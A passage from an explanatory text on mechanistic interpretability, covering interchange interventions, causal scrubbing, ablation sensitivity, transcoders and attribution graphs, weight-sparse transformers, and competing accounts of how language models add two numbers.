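Removing a part shows that it matters, but an explanation usually includes the further claim that the part holds a particular piece of information. Causal abstraction makes such claims precise. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present it in *Causal Abstraction* as the theory behind the search for algorithms that are simple enough to understand but still faithful to the network.

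The theory requires an algorithm with named intermediate values and a mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's states. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if corresponding changes to the algorithm's intermediate values and the network's states produce corresponding results.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that it computes (a + b) + c and that a certain group of units holds a + b. We can test this with a swap:

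1. Run the network on 4, 5, 6 and record the activations of those units. If the claim is right, they represent 9.
2. Run it on 1, 2, 3, but replace the activations of those units with the recorded ones.
3. Compare the output with the algorithm's. The algorithm now adds 9 and 3, so the network should output 12, although neither set of numbers adds up to 12.

One swap isn't enough, because if the units hold b + c, the network would add 1 and 11 and also output 12. A second swap, using activations recorded from 4, 5, 7, distinguishes the two possibilities.

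| What the units hold | Output after a swap from 4, 5, 6 | Output after a swap from 4, 5, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 |
| a alone | 9 | 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

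Wang and colleagues ran swaps of this kind on the S-inhibition heads to test whether these heads reduce the name movers' attention to a particular name or to a particular place in the sentence. The input sentence always had the names in the order Mary, John, John, but the outputs of the S-inhibition heads came from a second sentence with a different order.

| Names in the second sentence | Repeated name | Where it first appears | Logit difference, Mary minus John |
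|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | John | Second | 3.55 |
| John, Mary, Mary | Mary | Second | 1.77 |
| John, Mary, John | John | First | −0.99 |
| Mary, John, Mary | Mary | First | −3.16 |

Place and name both have an effect, but place has a larger one. Changing only the place makes the model prefer "John". Wang and colleagues found that 2.31P + 0.99N approximates the results, where P is 1 for the original place and −1 for the reversed place, and N is defined the same way for the name. This formula is a small runnable description of what one group of heads contributes. It predicts −3.30 for the last row, close to the −3.16 they measured.

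A network can store a value across several units that also hold other values. In an earlier example, one animal had neurons h1 and h2, while another had p = h1 + h2 and q = h1 − h2. To change h2 from 1 to 0 in the second animal while keeping h1 at 1, an experimenter would have to change p from 2 to 1 and q from 0 to 1. Researchers make this kind of change in a network by translating the activations into new coordinates, swapping one coordinate, and translating back. A computer can search for the coordinates that make the swaps succeed most often.

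Researchers still have to propose the algorithm. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, because researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the network's structure.

### Scrubbing away everything else

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from Redwood Research, where Wang's team worked, tests a whole hypothesis at once. If an activation is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the method replaces it with its value on a random input. If the activation is supposed to represent some property, the replacement comes from another input with the same property. The method works back from the output, making every replacement the hypothesis allows, and measures how much of the performance remains.

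For example, one false hypothesis about the small network from the first section is that it computes plain OR, so that h1 matters and h2 doesn't. Scrubbing gives h2 its activation from a random one of the four input combinations, so h2 is 1 a quarter of the time. The output is then always right when both inputs are off, right three times in four when one is on, and right one time in four when both are on. The average accuracy is 69%, compared with 100% for the intact network and 50% when h1 is random too. Scrubbing under the hypothesis "OR but not AND" leaves accuracy at 100%, because the replacements it allows never change h1 or h2.

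One of Redwood Research's published tests examines a hypothesis about a small transformer that classifies rows of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The hypothesis is that two attention heads check whether the row starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that closing parentheses don't outnumber opening ones at any point along the row.

Suppose the network reads (()), which is balanced. We replace the first two heads' outputs with their outputs on )(, which passes their check, and the third head's output with its output on ((((, which passes the other check. We take everything else that feeds into the answer from a random row. If this account is right, the network should still answer "balanced", even though neither )( nor (((( is balanced. Redwood Research used tests like this to refine its account of the network.

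An incorrect hypothesis can pass the test, as Redwood Research acknowledges. The test checks whether an activation sorts the inputs into the groups the hypothesis claims, but not what label each group should have. For example, it can't distinguish whether h1 represents "at least one input is on" or "both inputs are off", because both properties divide the inputs in the same way.

### How the ablation changes the score

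Redwood Research recommends random replacement because other kinds of ablation can put a network into a state it never normally enters. In the small network, h2 averages 0.25 over the four inputs, but it is always 0 or 1 when the network runs normally. Holding it at 0.25 makes the network compute OR, which is right for three of the four inputs, so the same false hypothesis scores 75% with averages and 69% with random replacements. If the average came from examples in which both inputs were usually on, h2 would be above 0.5, the output would always be 0, and the score would drop to 50%.

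Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same problem in GPT-2. They list six choices that go into an ablation, including which components to ablate, what value to substitute and at which words to substitute it. Each of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made a different combination of choices.

They then retested the name-completion circuit, which had originally scored 87%. Scores were lower when they used random replacements instead of averages, and when they ablated the other heads at every word instead of only at the words the circuit specifies. Cutting individual connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. The version of the test that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis cuts connections at particular words. Its median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred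 the right name more strongly than GPT-2 did.

Even the order of averaging and calculating percentages affects the circuit's score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit recovers 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first.

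The scores also vary greatly between sentences. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full model gives the two names nearly equal probability. This variation seems more serious than the choice of ablation, because an explanation meant to run on new inputs should be about right on each of them, and errors on individual inputs can cancel out in an average of 87%.

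The choice of ablation can be a legitimate part of the question. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its workings were known. It calculates what proportion of the letters so far are x. One connection carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input of a given length. Replacing that signal with the one from another input changes nothing, so the connection looks irrelevant, but it looks essential if the signal is replaced with zeros, because the position information is lost.

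Three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to make mistakes on this network and a similar one. The methods used random replacements, or approximations to them, but researchers had scored them against the circuit found by setting activations to zero. All three methods scored perfectly when Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for the methods and the reference circuit.

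They conclude that a circuit is correct only relative to an ablation. Researchers should replace activations with zeros if they want the circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 expect a name, or with averages if they take that expectation for granted. They also ask researchers to describe their procedure exactly and to report the worst cases as well as the average. Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof would avoid the need to choose an ablation, but researchers have done that only for very small networks.

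### Many explanations that pass

Several explanations may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on the task from the first section, which is to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Their network had two hidden layers of three units each, few enough to check every possible circuit.

They found 85 circuits that each gave all the right answers on their own. For each circuit, they counted the ways to read its units as logic gates consistently with their activations, and found 535.8 on average, or about 45,500 in total. They also started with two algorithms for the task and looked for groups of units where every swap gave the algorithm's answer. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a combined 159 ways.

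One unit can have several readings. Suppose its activation is x1 + x2, which is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", and AND if we count only 2 as "on". Both readings fit the unit's activations, as long as some reading of the later units fits too.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, which agrees with Cao and Yamins's idea that harder demands leave fewer solutions. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

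These totals probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, but a network can contain two copies of an algorithm, as GPT-2 does with its name movers and their backups. An explanation that included both copies would be better than either circuit alone, and a circuit that left one out would score worse on Wang and colleagues' completeness test. However, two different algorithms also passed every swap, and that disagreement is harder to explain away.

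Méloux and colleagues suggest several responses. One is to accept many explanations and judge them by how useful they are, for example in predicting or controlling the network. Another is to demand more of an explanation, such as a causal reason for leaving out each component it omits. They don't think preferring the smallest circuit would solve the problem, since it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation because it has one extra unit.

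### When the mapping does the work

Swap tests are also weaker when researchers have more freedom to translate activations into new coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible translation is allowed, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it.

The proof's two main assumptions are that every layer's activations still reveal exactly which input the network received, and that every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output. The first assumption means that a complicated enough translation can identify the input, calculate whatever intermediate value the algorithm needs, and present it as a coordinate. When someone swaps that coordinate, the second assumption allows the translation back to choose activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires, so the swap succeeds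 with the translation doing the calculation.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested a simple algorithm for the name-completion task on Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, using a neural network as the translation. The algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and answers accordingly. The swaps succeeded every time, even in untrained models with random weights. With the largest model they tested, an eight-layer translation gave nearly perfect results at every stage of training, though the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

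The most common reply is to restrict the translation. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear translations, the success rate followed the model's progress at the task and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. Cao and Yamins restrict the mapping from a network to a brain for similar reasons, but they can base the restriction on how one animal's brain maps to another's. The linear restriction depends on the assumption that networks represent information linearly, and some evidence suggests they don't always. Even linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may supply some of the answer.

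A second reply is to test the translation on new inputs. The flexible translation failed when Sutter and colleagues fitted it on one set of names and tested it on another. The theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Testing on new inputs applies the demand for runnability to the mapping as well as the explanation. It is a useful but incomplete safeguard, because the flexible translations did work on new sentences with familiar names.

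One could also penalize a translation for its complexity, as Gauderis and colleagues penalize an explanation for its length. An algorithm that needs an eight-layer network as its translation would then be penalized heavily. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy, and they recommend deciding case by case.

### Whether two models share an explanation

If many descriptions fit one network, it helps to know which of them really differ. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Descriptions that differ only in wording are therefore equivalent.

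The method estimates equivalence from samples because nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation. It makes variants of each model by altering components outside the model's circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then checks whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. The score is 0 if the model is always closer to its own variants, and 1 if it is closer to them only half the time, which means the two models are indistinguishable.

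They first tried this on transformers they had built by hand to check whether ten numbers include each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the designs sorted the numbers and two counted them. The sorting designs scored an average of 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the counting designs. So the score reflects degrees of similarity, not just exact matches.

Earlier researchers had reported that, for name completion, GPT-2 small and medium share a circuit and Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. Sun and Toneva's scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a much larger one.

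The method compares explanations but does not produce them, and it shares some of the difficulties described earlier. It measures similarity with linear maps, so it relies on the same assumption about linear representation. It also requires identifying which components lie outside each model's circuit, and Miller and colleagues' results suggest that this can depend on the ablation used.

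## Simplified stand-ins for whole language models

The GPT-2 circuit covers one task, is made of whole attention heads, and runs only inside GPT-2. Researchers have since tried to build simpler versions of entire language models from parts that people can read. Some replace components of an existing model with readable ones. Others train a new model with very few connections, or split an existing model's weights into simpler pieces.

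### Why single units make poor parts

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives superposition as a likely reason. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has units, so it has to spread each concept over many units.

To see how this can work, suppose a model has only two activations in which to represent three features. It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

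- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for A, we multiply each activation by the matching number in A's direction, add the products, and replace a negative result with 0. The check gives 1 when only A is present, and 0 when only B or only C is. The checks for B and C work the same way. But we can't distinguish B from C by the first activation alone, because it is −0.5 for both.

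This works only if few features are present at once. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for A and B each give 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and every check gives 0.

The sparse autoencoder, the tool that found the missing curve detectors in InceptionV1, learns directions like these from a model's activations. It has many more features than the layer has units, and it is trained to reconstruct the activations with only a few features active. Training doesn't specify what the features should mean, so people name a feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it.

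A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain but not how the layer computed them. A transcoder has the same design but learns to produce a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer.

### Replacing the feedforward layers

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the model's running list of numbers at one layer, and can then contribute to the output of the feedforward layer there and at every later layer. If x is the list at layer ℓ, the features' activations there are

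a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x)

where E(ℓ) is a matrix of learned weights and JumpReLU sets any result below a threshold to 0. The transcoder's version of the feedforward layer's output adds up contributions from all the features up to that point:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

The matrices D are also learned. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the original output, plus a penalty that grows with the number and strength of active features.

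The team trained transcoders for a small research model with 18 layers and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of the time. The largest for the small model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each token (a word or piece of a word) and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token and an error of about 21.7%. Training takes a lot of computing time. The team estimated that a transcoder with 5 million features for a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a high-end graphics chip.

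The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of every feedforward layer. It keeps the original attention layers, which compute their attention patterns afresh for each input. The replacement can therefore run on any text, though only its feedforward part consists of readable features.

With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement and the original had the same most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The team had selected prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes the easy predictions, so the two models may agree more often on ordinary text. But if each token had an independent 50% chance of matching, they would agree on ten tokens in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts.

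Errors build up because the transcoder learned from the original model's activations, while each layer of the replacement receives the approximate output of the layers before it. If each of the transcoder's 17 layers preserved 95% of the relevant information it received, about 42% would be left at the end.

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against generalising from the 50% figure. It comes from a relatively small model and short texts similar to those the transcoder learned from, and it measures agreement only on the most likely token. They recommend measuring the match again for each model and task. Researchers including Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and elsewhere have since reproduced and extended the work.

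### An exact match on one prompt

To explain what the original does with a particular prompt, a model that disagrees with it half the time isn't good enough. Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a local replacement model for each prompt they studied. It copies several things from the original's run on that prompt:

| Component | Replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward layers | Transcoder features | Transcoder features plus a recorded error term |
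| Where attention heads look | Worked out afresh by the original's heads | Copied from the original's run |
| What the heads pass on | The original's weights | The original's weights |
| Normalisation, which rescales the running list | Worked out afresh | Copied from the original's run |
| Needs a run of the original first | No | Yes, for every prompt |

The error term is the difference between the original's output and the transcoder's. Suppose a feedforward layer adds 5.0 to some number in the list, but the features add only 4.2. The local model adds the missing 0.8 as a constant. With this correction at every layer, the local model's activations and output exactly match the original's.

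This match isn't evidence for the explanation, because adding back the errors would make any set of features match. The local model also isn't runnable in Cao and Yamins's sense, since a new prompt needs new error terms and attention patterns from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function exactly at one point and gets worse further away.

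The copying does make the computation easier to trace. The features' thresholds are the only nonlinear steps left, so the input to each feature is a sum of separate contributions. For example, if an earlier feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to a later feature is 0.3, it contributes 0.6 to the later feature's input. Researchers draw these contributions as an attribution graph whose nodes are features, words, error terms and possible outputs.

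In one example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote acronyms with the right letter in the right place. These lead to a feature that promotes "DAG". Other features activate when the current token is inside an acronym.

A full graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. The team typically removed about nine in ten nodes, and the smaller graph explained 20% less of the behaviour. It often still had hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The team then grouped related features by hand and labelled each group, so the short explanation of the acronym example is already a simplification of the graph.

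### Testing the graph on the original

The local model matches the original model by construction, so the test is whether it still matches after a change. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed groups of features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. These experiments resemble the swap tests in the last section, but the features come from the transcoder rather than from a proposed algorithm. In the acronym example, suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote words starting with "DA", as predicted.

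Across 20 prompts, they also compared each feature's influence on later features in the graph with the effect of removing it from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly. This is good, but part of the agreement is nearly automatic. The team kept attention patterns fixed in these experiments too, so if the graph has a direct connection from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will almost always weaken B. Only the indirect effects, such as whether a third feature then weakens as well, are a real test of the graph.

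The tests on individual prompts were also fairly easy to pass. The team often had to set a feature well below zero, rather than to zero, to change the output noticeably. They also tried several ranges of layers and typically used the one with the largest effect.

A stricter test makes the same change in both models and compares all the effects that follow. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where identical directions would give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The match became much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger transcoders were better at reconstructing the original's activations but did slightly worse on this test, so reconstruction error is an unreliable guide to whether a transcoder works the way the original does.

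### Where copying hides the explanation

For some prompts, the local model copies the interesting step. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The attribution graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the attention heads attended to it, which is that "Sally" had followed "Aunt" before. Older work on induction heads did explain this, and Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method could count as a step backwards here.

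Multiple-choice questions cause the same problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku picked option B, 1945, for the year the Second World War ended. According to the graph, it answered "B" because of a feature that responds to text after "(B)". The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information affected the answer through attention. The method is more useful when attention isn't central to the explanation, as with the sums in the next section.

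Error terms can also hide the explanation. Haiku refused a scrambled-spelling request for malware, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. An error term corrects the local model's output without explaining anything, much like the filler terms Craver warned about.

### Training a model with few connections

Researchers can avoid these approximations by training a model that is easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with models that predict Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over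 many other units.

They tested the models on 20 simple two-choice tasks, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept the loss to 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer, when everything outside the circuit was held at its average activation. On average, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models equally good at predicting code. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance.

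These averages came from the models' general training data, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences that matched the test sentences. The parts outside the circuit therefore contribute the same constants for every input and every task, and the circuit does all the computation that depends on the input. This makes the circuit much closer to a runnable explanation than the GPT-2 circuit was. Gao and colleagues still regard using average values as an imperfect test, and say that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

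The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a single unit, a single channel of an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one number. A person can run it with a pencil:

1. One unit becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head looks for the place where the first unit was active and copies the second unit's activation from there.
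4. A positive value raises the score of a double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The task uses 9 of them, and the explanation doesn't cover the other 32. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in the training data.

### An explanation that predicts new mistakes

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages this signal over the text so far. A second head uses the average to measure how deeply the list is nested. If the average is above a threshold, the model closes the list with two brackets.

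Anyone who understands this can predict which inputs will make the model fail. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 50 tokens they give only 0.04. If the threshold were 0.1, the model would mistake the longer nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues tested the whole model on long lists, and it made this mistake. They also made it close two brackets after a flat list by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

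This is stronger evidence than matching the model's correct answers, because the explanation led the researchers to errors that someone who knew only the task would not expect. The explanation is still incomplete. The simplest diagram of this circuit has 7 nodes and 4 connections, but it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 feedforward units, which add 1,217 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers also chose the three circuits to interpret by hand because those circuits looked simple, and each took about a day.

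### The cost of sparsity, and bridges to ordinary models

At a given size, a sparser model has smaller circuits but makes worse predictions. Increasing the size without adding non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

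More recent work has looked at the weights one by one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined one of OpenAI's sparse models, a pair of sparse and ordinary models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, a much larger fraction than in the ordinary ones. Zero weights need no explanation, so together with the explained weights they make up a large share of a sparse model's weights. This doesn't mean that a person could combine these explanations into an understanding of the whole model.

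A sparse model is also a different model from the one people use. Gao and colleagues therefore trained some sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate one model's activations into the other's before every attention and feedforward layer. Training rewarded matching the ordinary model's predictions even when the computation switched from one model to the other partway through.

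The researchers tested the bridges by changing one channel in the sparse model and translating that change into the ordinary model. In the first test, they gave the ordinary model a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then set the channel for quotation mark type as if the mark were single. The ordinary model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the second test, they tried to make the model treat "return True" like "while True", which needs a colon after it. The colon became more likely, but the effect was weaker. Both tests used models with four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary. Using a bridge also brings back the approximation problem, because the explanation of the ordinary model is only as accurate as the translation.

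### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition also works on weights, but it leaves the original model unchanged. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced one version in early 2025, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey followed it with *Stochastic parameter decomposition* later that year. According to Gao and colleagues, both methods split a network's weights into a sum of simple components, with the aim that as few as possible matter for any one input.

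For example, suppose a layer turns the inputs x1 and x2 into the outputs 2x1 + x2 and x1 + 2x2. Every weight seems to matter for every input. But we can rewrite the outputs as

- 1.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 − x2)
- 1.5(x1 + x2) − 0.5(x1 − x2)

The weights are now the sum of two components, one that uses only the sum of the inputs and another that uses only their difference. When the inputs are equal, we can remove the second component without changing the output. When they are opposite, such as 1 and −1, we can remove the first. If a network mostly receives inputs of these two kinds, this description is better than a list of four weights.

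If the components add up exactly to the original weights, running all of them is the same as running the original, with no error terms. The description is then runnable only in a trivial sense, like the equations of the small network in the first section. The informative claim is that a few components are enough for a particular input, which researchers can test by removing the others. A decomposition could also include the weights that determine where attention heads attend, which the transcoder leaves unchanged.

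There is less evidence for this approach than for the other two. Ameisen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it had had initial success on a small scale. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) explores related ideas. But the 2026 study of individual weights used sparse models partly because researchers had not yet identified readable components in the weights of ordinary models.

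### Matching the output by other means

The small networks from the first section show how a transcoder could learn the wrong mechanism. In the original network, the middle units h1 and h2 send h1 − h2 to the output unit, while in the rival network, the middle units g1 and g2 send g1 + g2. These two values are equal on all four inputs, so a transcoder could replace h1 and h2 with g1 and g2 without any reconstruction error.

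Training would even favour the rival, though it is the wrong mechanism, because it incurs a smaller penalty on active features. An average of 1 feature is active per input with h1 and h2, but only 0.5 with g1 and g2, since neither g1 nor g2 is active when both inputs are on. The rival would fail only on a new kind of input, such as 0.7 for both.

Researchers had seen such failures before transcoders became popular. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Dan Friedman and colleagues simplified small transformers, for instance by reducing the number of dimensions in their activations. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar kinds of input but less well on new kinds. These methods were earlier and cruder than transcoders, but the same reasoning applies. Ameisen and colleagues accept that even a transcoder with no error on its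 training data might have learned a different function. They hope that training on varied texts and having to match every layer, instead of just the final output, make this less likely.

They also found a case where the cross-layer transcoder may have changed the mechanism. Asked which country goes with Copenhagen as Croatia goes with Zagreb, the 18-layer model answers "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contains a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduces to features in the first layer. The layer-by-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which features for the two places strengthen each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this. It is easier to read, but it is wrong about the mechanism if the original model does build up the answer this way.

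In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) object to simplified stand-ins in general. They accept that stand-ins can be useful for analysis and debugging, but argue that researchers have to impose abstractions to make them readable, and that people can then mistake those abstractions for the model's own concepts.

The argument is conceptual, but some experimental results support it. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active for all of them. A group labelled "say 'during'" would therefore be the researchers' own construction. Barez and colleagues report that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, although broader groups of features may be more stable.

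Pafla and colleagues want explanations that let people check how changing an input would affect the result. They describe a clinic that adds 1 point for an abnormal heart tracing, 1 for raised troponin (a protein that indicates heart damage) and 0.5 for being over 65, and subtracts 1 for a clear cause unrelated to the heart. Patients with at least 2 points see a specialist the same day. A nurse can work out that a 70-year-old with an abnormal tracing has 1.5 points, and that raised troponin would bring the total to 2.5. A chatbot may give sensible reasons for the same decision without specifying what would change it.

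The bracket circuit does well by this standard because a reader can use it to predict which lists will cause mistakes. An attribution graph does less well because its predictions apply to one prompt and become unreliable several layers after a change. Even a label that researchers made up can meet the standard if it leads to correct predictions about the original model.

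## How a language model adds two numbers, and at which level to say so

Addition is a good test of explanations because everyone knows the right answer and many people know more than one way to get it. Researchers have published several accounts of how language models add two numbers without writing out steps. One describes transcoder features, another describes single units, and a third describes shapes formed by many units. The models are small or old by current standards, but we can still use them to ask whether all three accounts can be true.

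### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". The graph has two paths. On one, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for their last digits lead to a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and then to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

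We can run this description on other sums. Suppose the rough path rounds both numbers to the nearest ten. For 36 + 59 it gives 100, which is equally close to 95 and 105. For 34 + 54 it gives 80, and the nearest number that ends in 8 is 78, but the right answer is 88. The rough path's estimate therefore has to be less than 5 away from the right answer, and the description leaves out how it gets that close. When it doesn't, the final answer should be wrong by a multiple of 10.

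The last-digit feature is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Someone who knew only the graph for 36 + 59 could have predicted this change, which is good evidence that the feature is a reusable part. How the model recognises that a citation calls for addition is still unexplained.

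These are selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The model's own account

When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for the answer it gave in this conversation had the same features as the graph for the bare sum. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model can add but has no insight into how it does so. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but the circuits that do the sums formed in a different way during training.

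The method in the reply is the wrong explanation of this model, even though it is easy to follow, runs on any two numbers and always gives the right answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, would call the method behaviourally faithful to the extent that it gives the same outputs as the model, but not explanatorily faithful, because its steps don't match the model's activations.

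The evidence that Haiku doesn't carry comes from a simplified graph, which may have left out a carrying step. Some other language models do seem to carry, since *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites work that found attention heads in them that route carries.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied single units in two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J (6 billion weights). They swapped activations between prompts to find the components that matter for arithmetic. In the smaller Llama model, these components accounted for 96% of performance, measured by the score the model gave the right answer. About 200 units (1.5%) in each of the later feedforward layers were enough to keep performance high.

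Many of these units follow a simple rule. One raises the scores of the numbers from 250 to 259 when the sum is in about that range. Another is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68. Other rules concern remainders, patterns of digits, or whether the two numbers are equal. No single unit determines the answer, but many of them should each slightly raise the score of the right number. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

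They compared the prompts that most activate each unit with the prompts each rule applies to, and counted an overlap of at least 60% as a match. By this standard, 91% of the important units matched at least one rule. Disabling all the units for one rule reduced accuracy on the prompts it applies to by an average of 29 percentage points from a baseline of 95%. It usually reduced accuracy less on other prompts.

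The account explains errors less well. Nikankin and colleagues found more matching units on the prompts the model got wrong than on those it got right, which counts against the idea that the model fails when too few rules apply. The units raised the right answer's score slightly less on the prompts it got wrong. This suggests where the failure happens, but it isn't enough to predict which wrong answer the model will give.

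People also can't run most of these rules without the network. To apply a rule like "active when the result is between 150 and 180" to a new problem, a person would first have to solve the problem. The unit isn't given the result either, so it computes something from the two numbers that distinguishes results in that range from others. An explanation of how the model does arithmetic has to include that computation.

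### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) began with how models represent numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, compared with 23% in Nikankin and colleagues' study, which used numbers up to 300 and gave the model no instructions.

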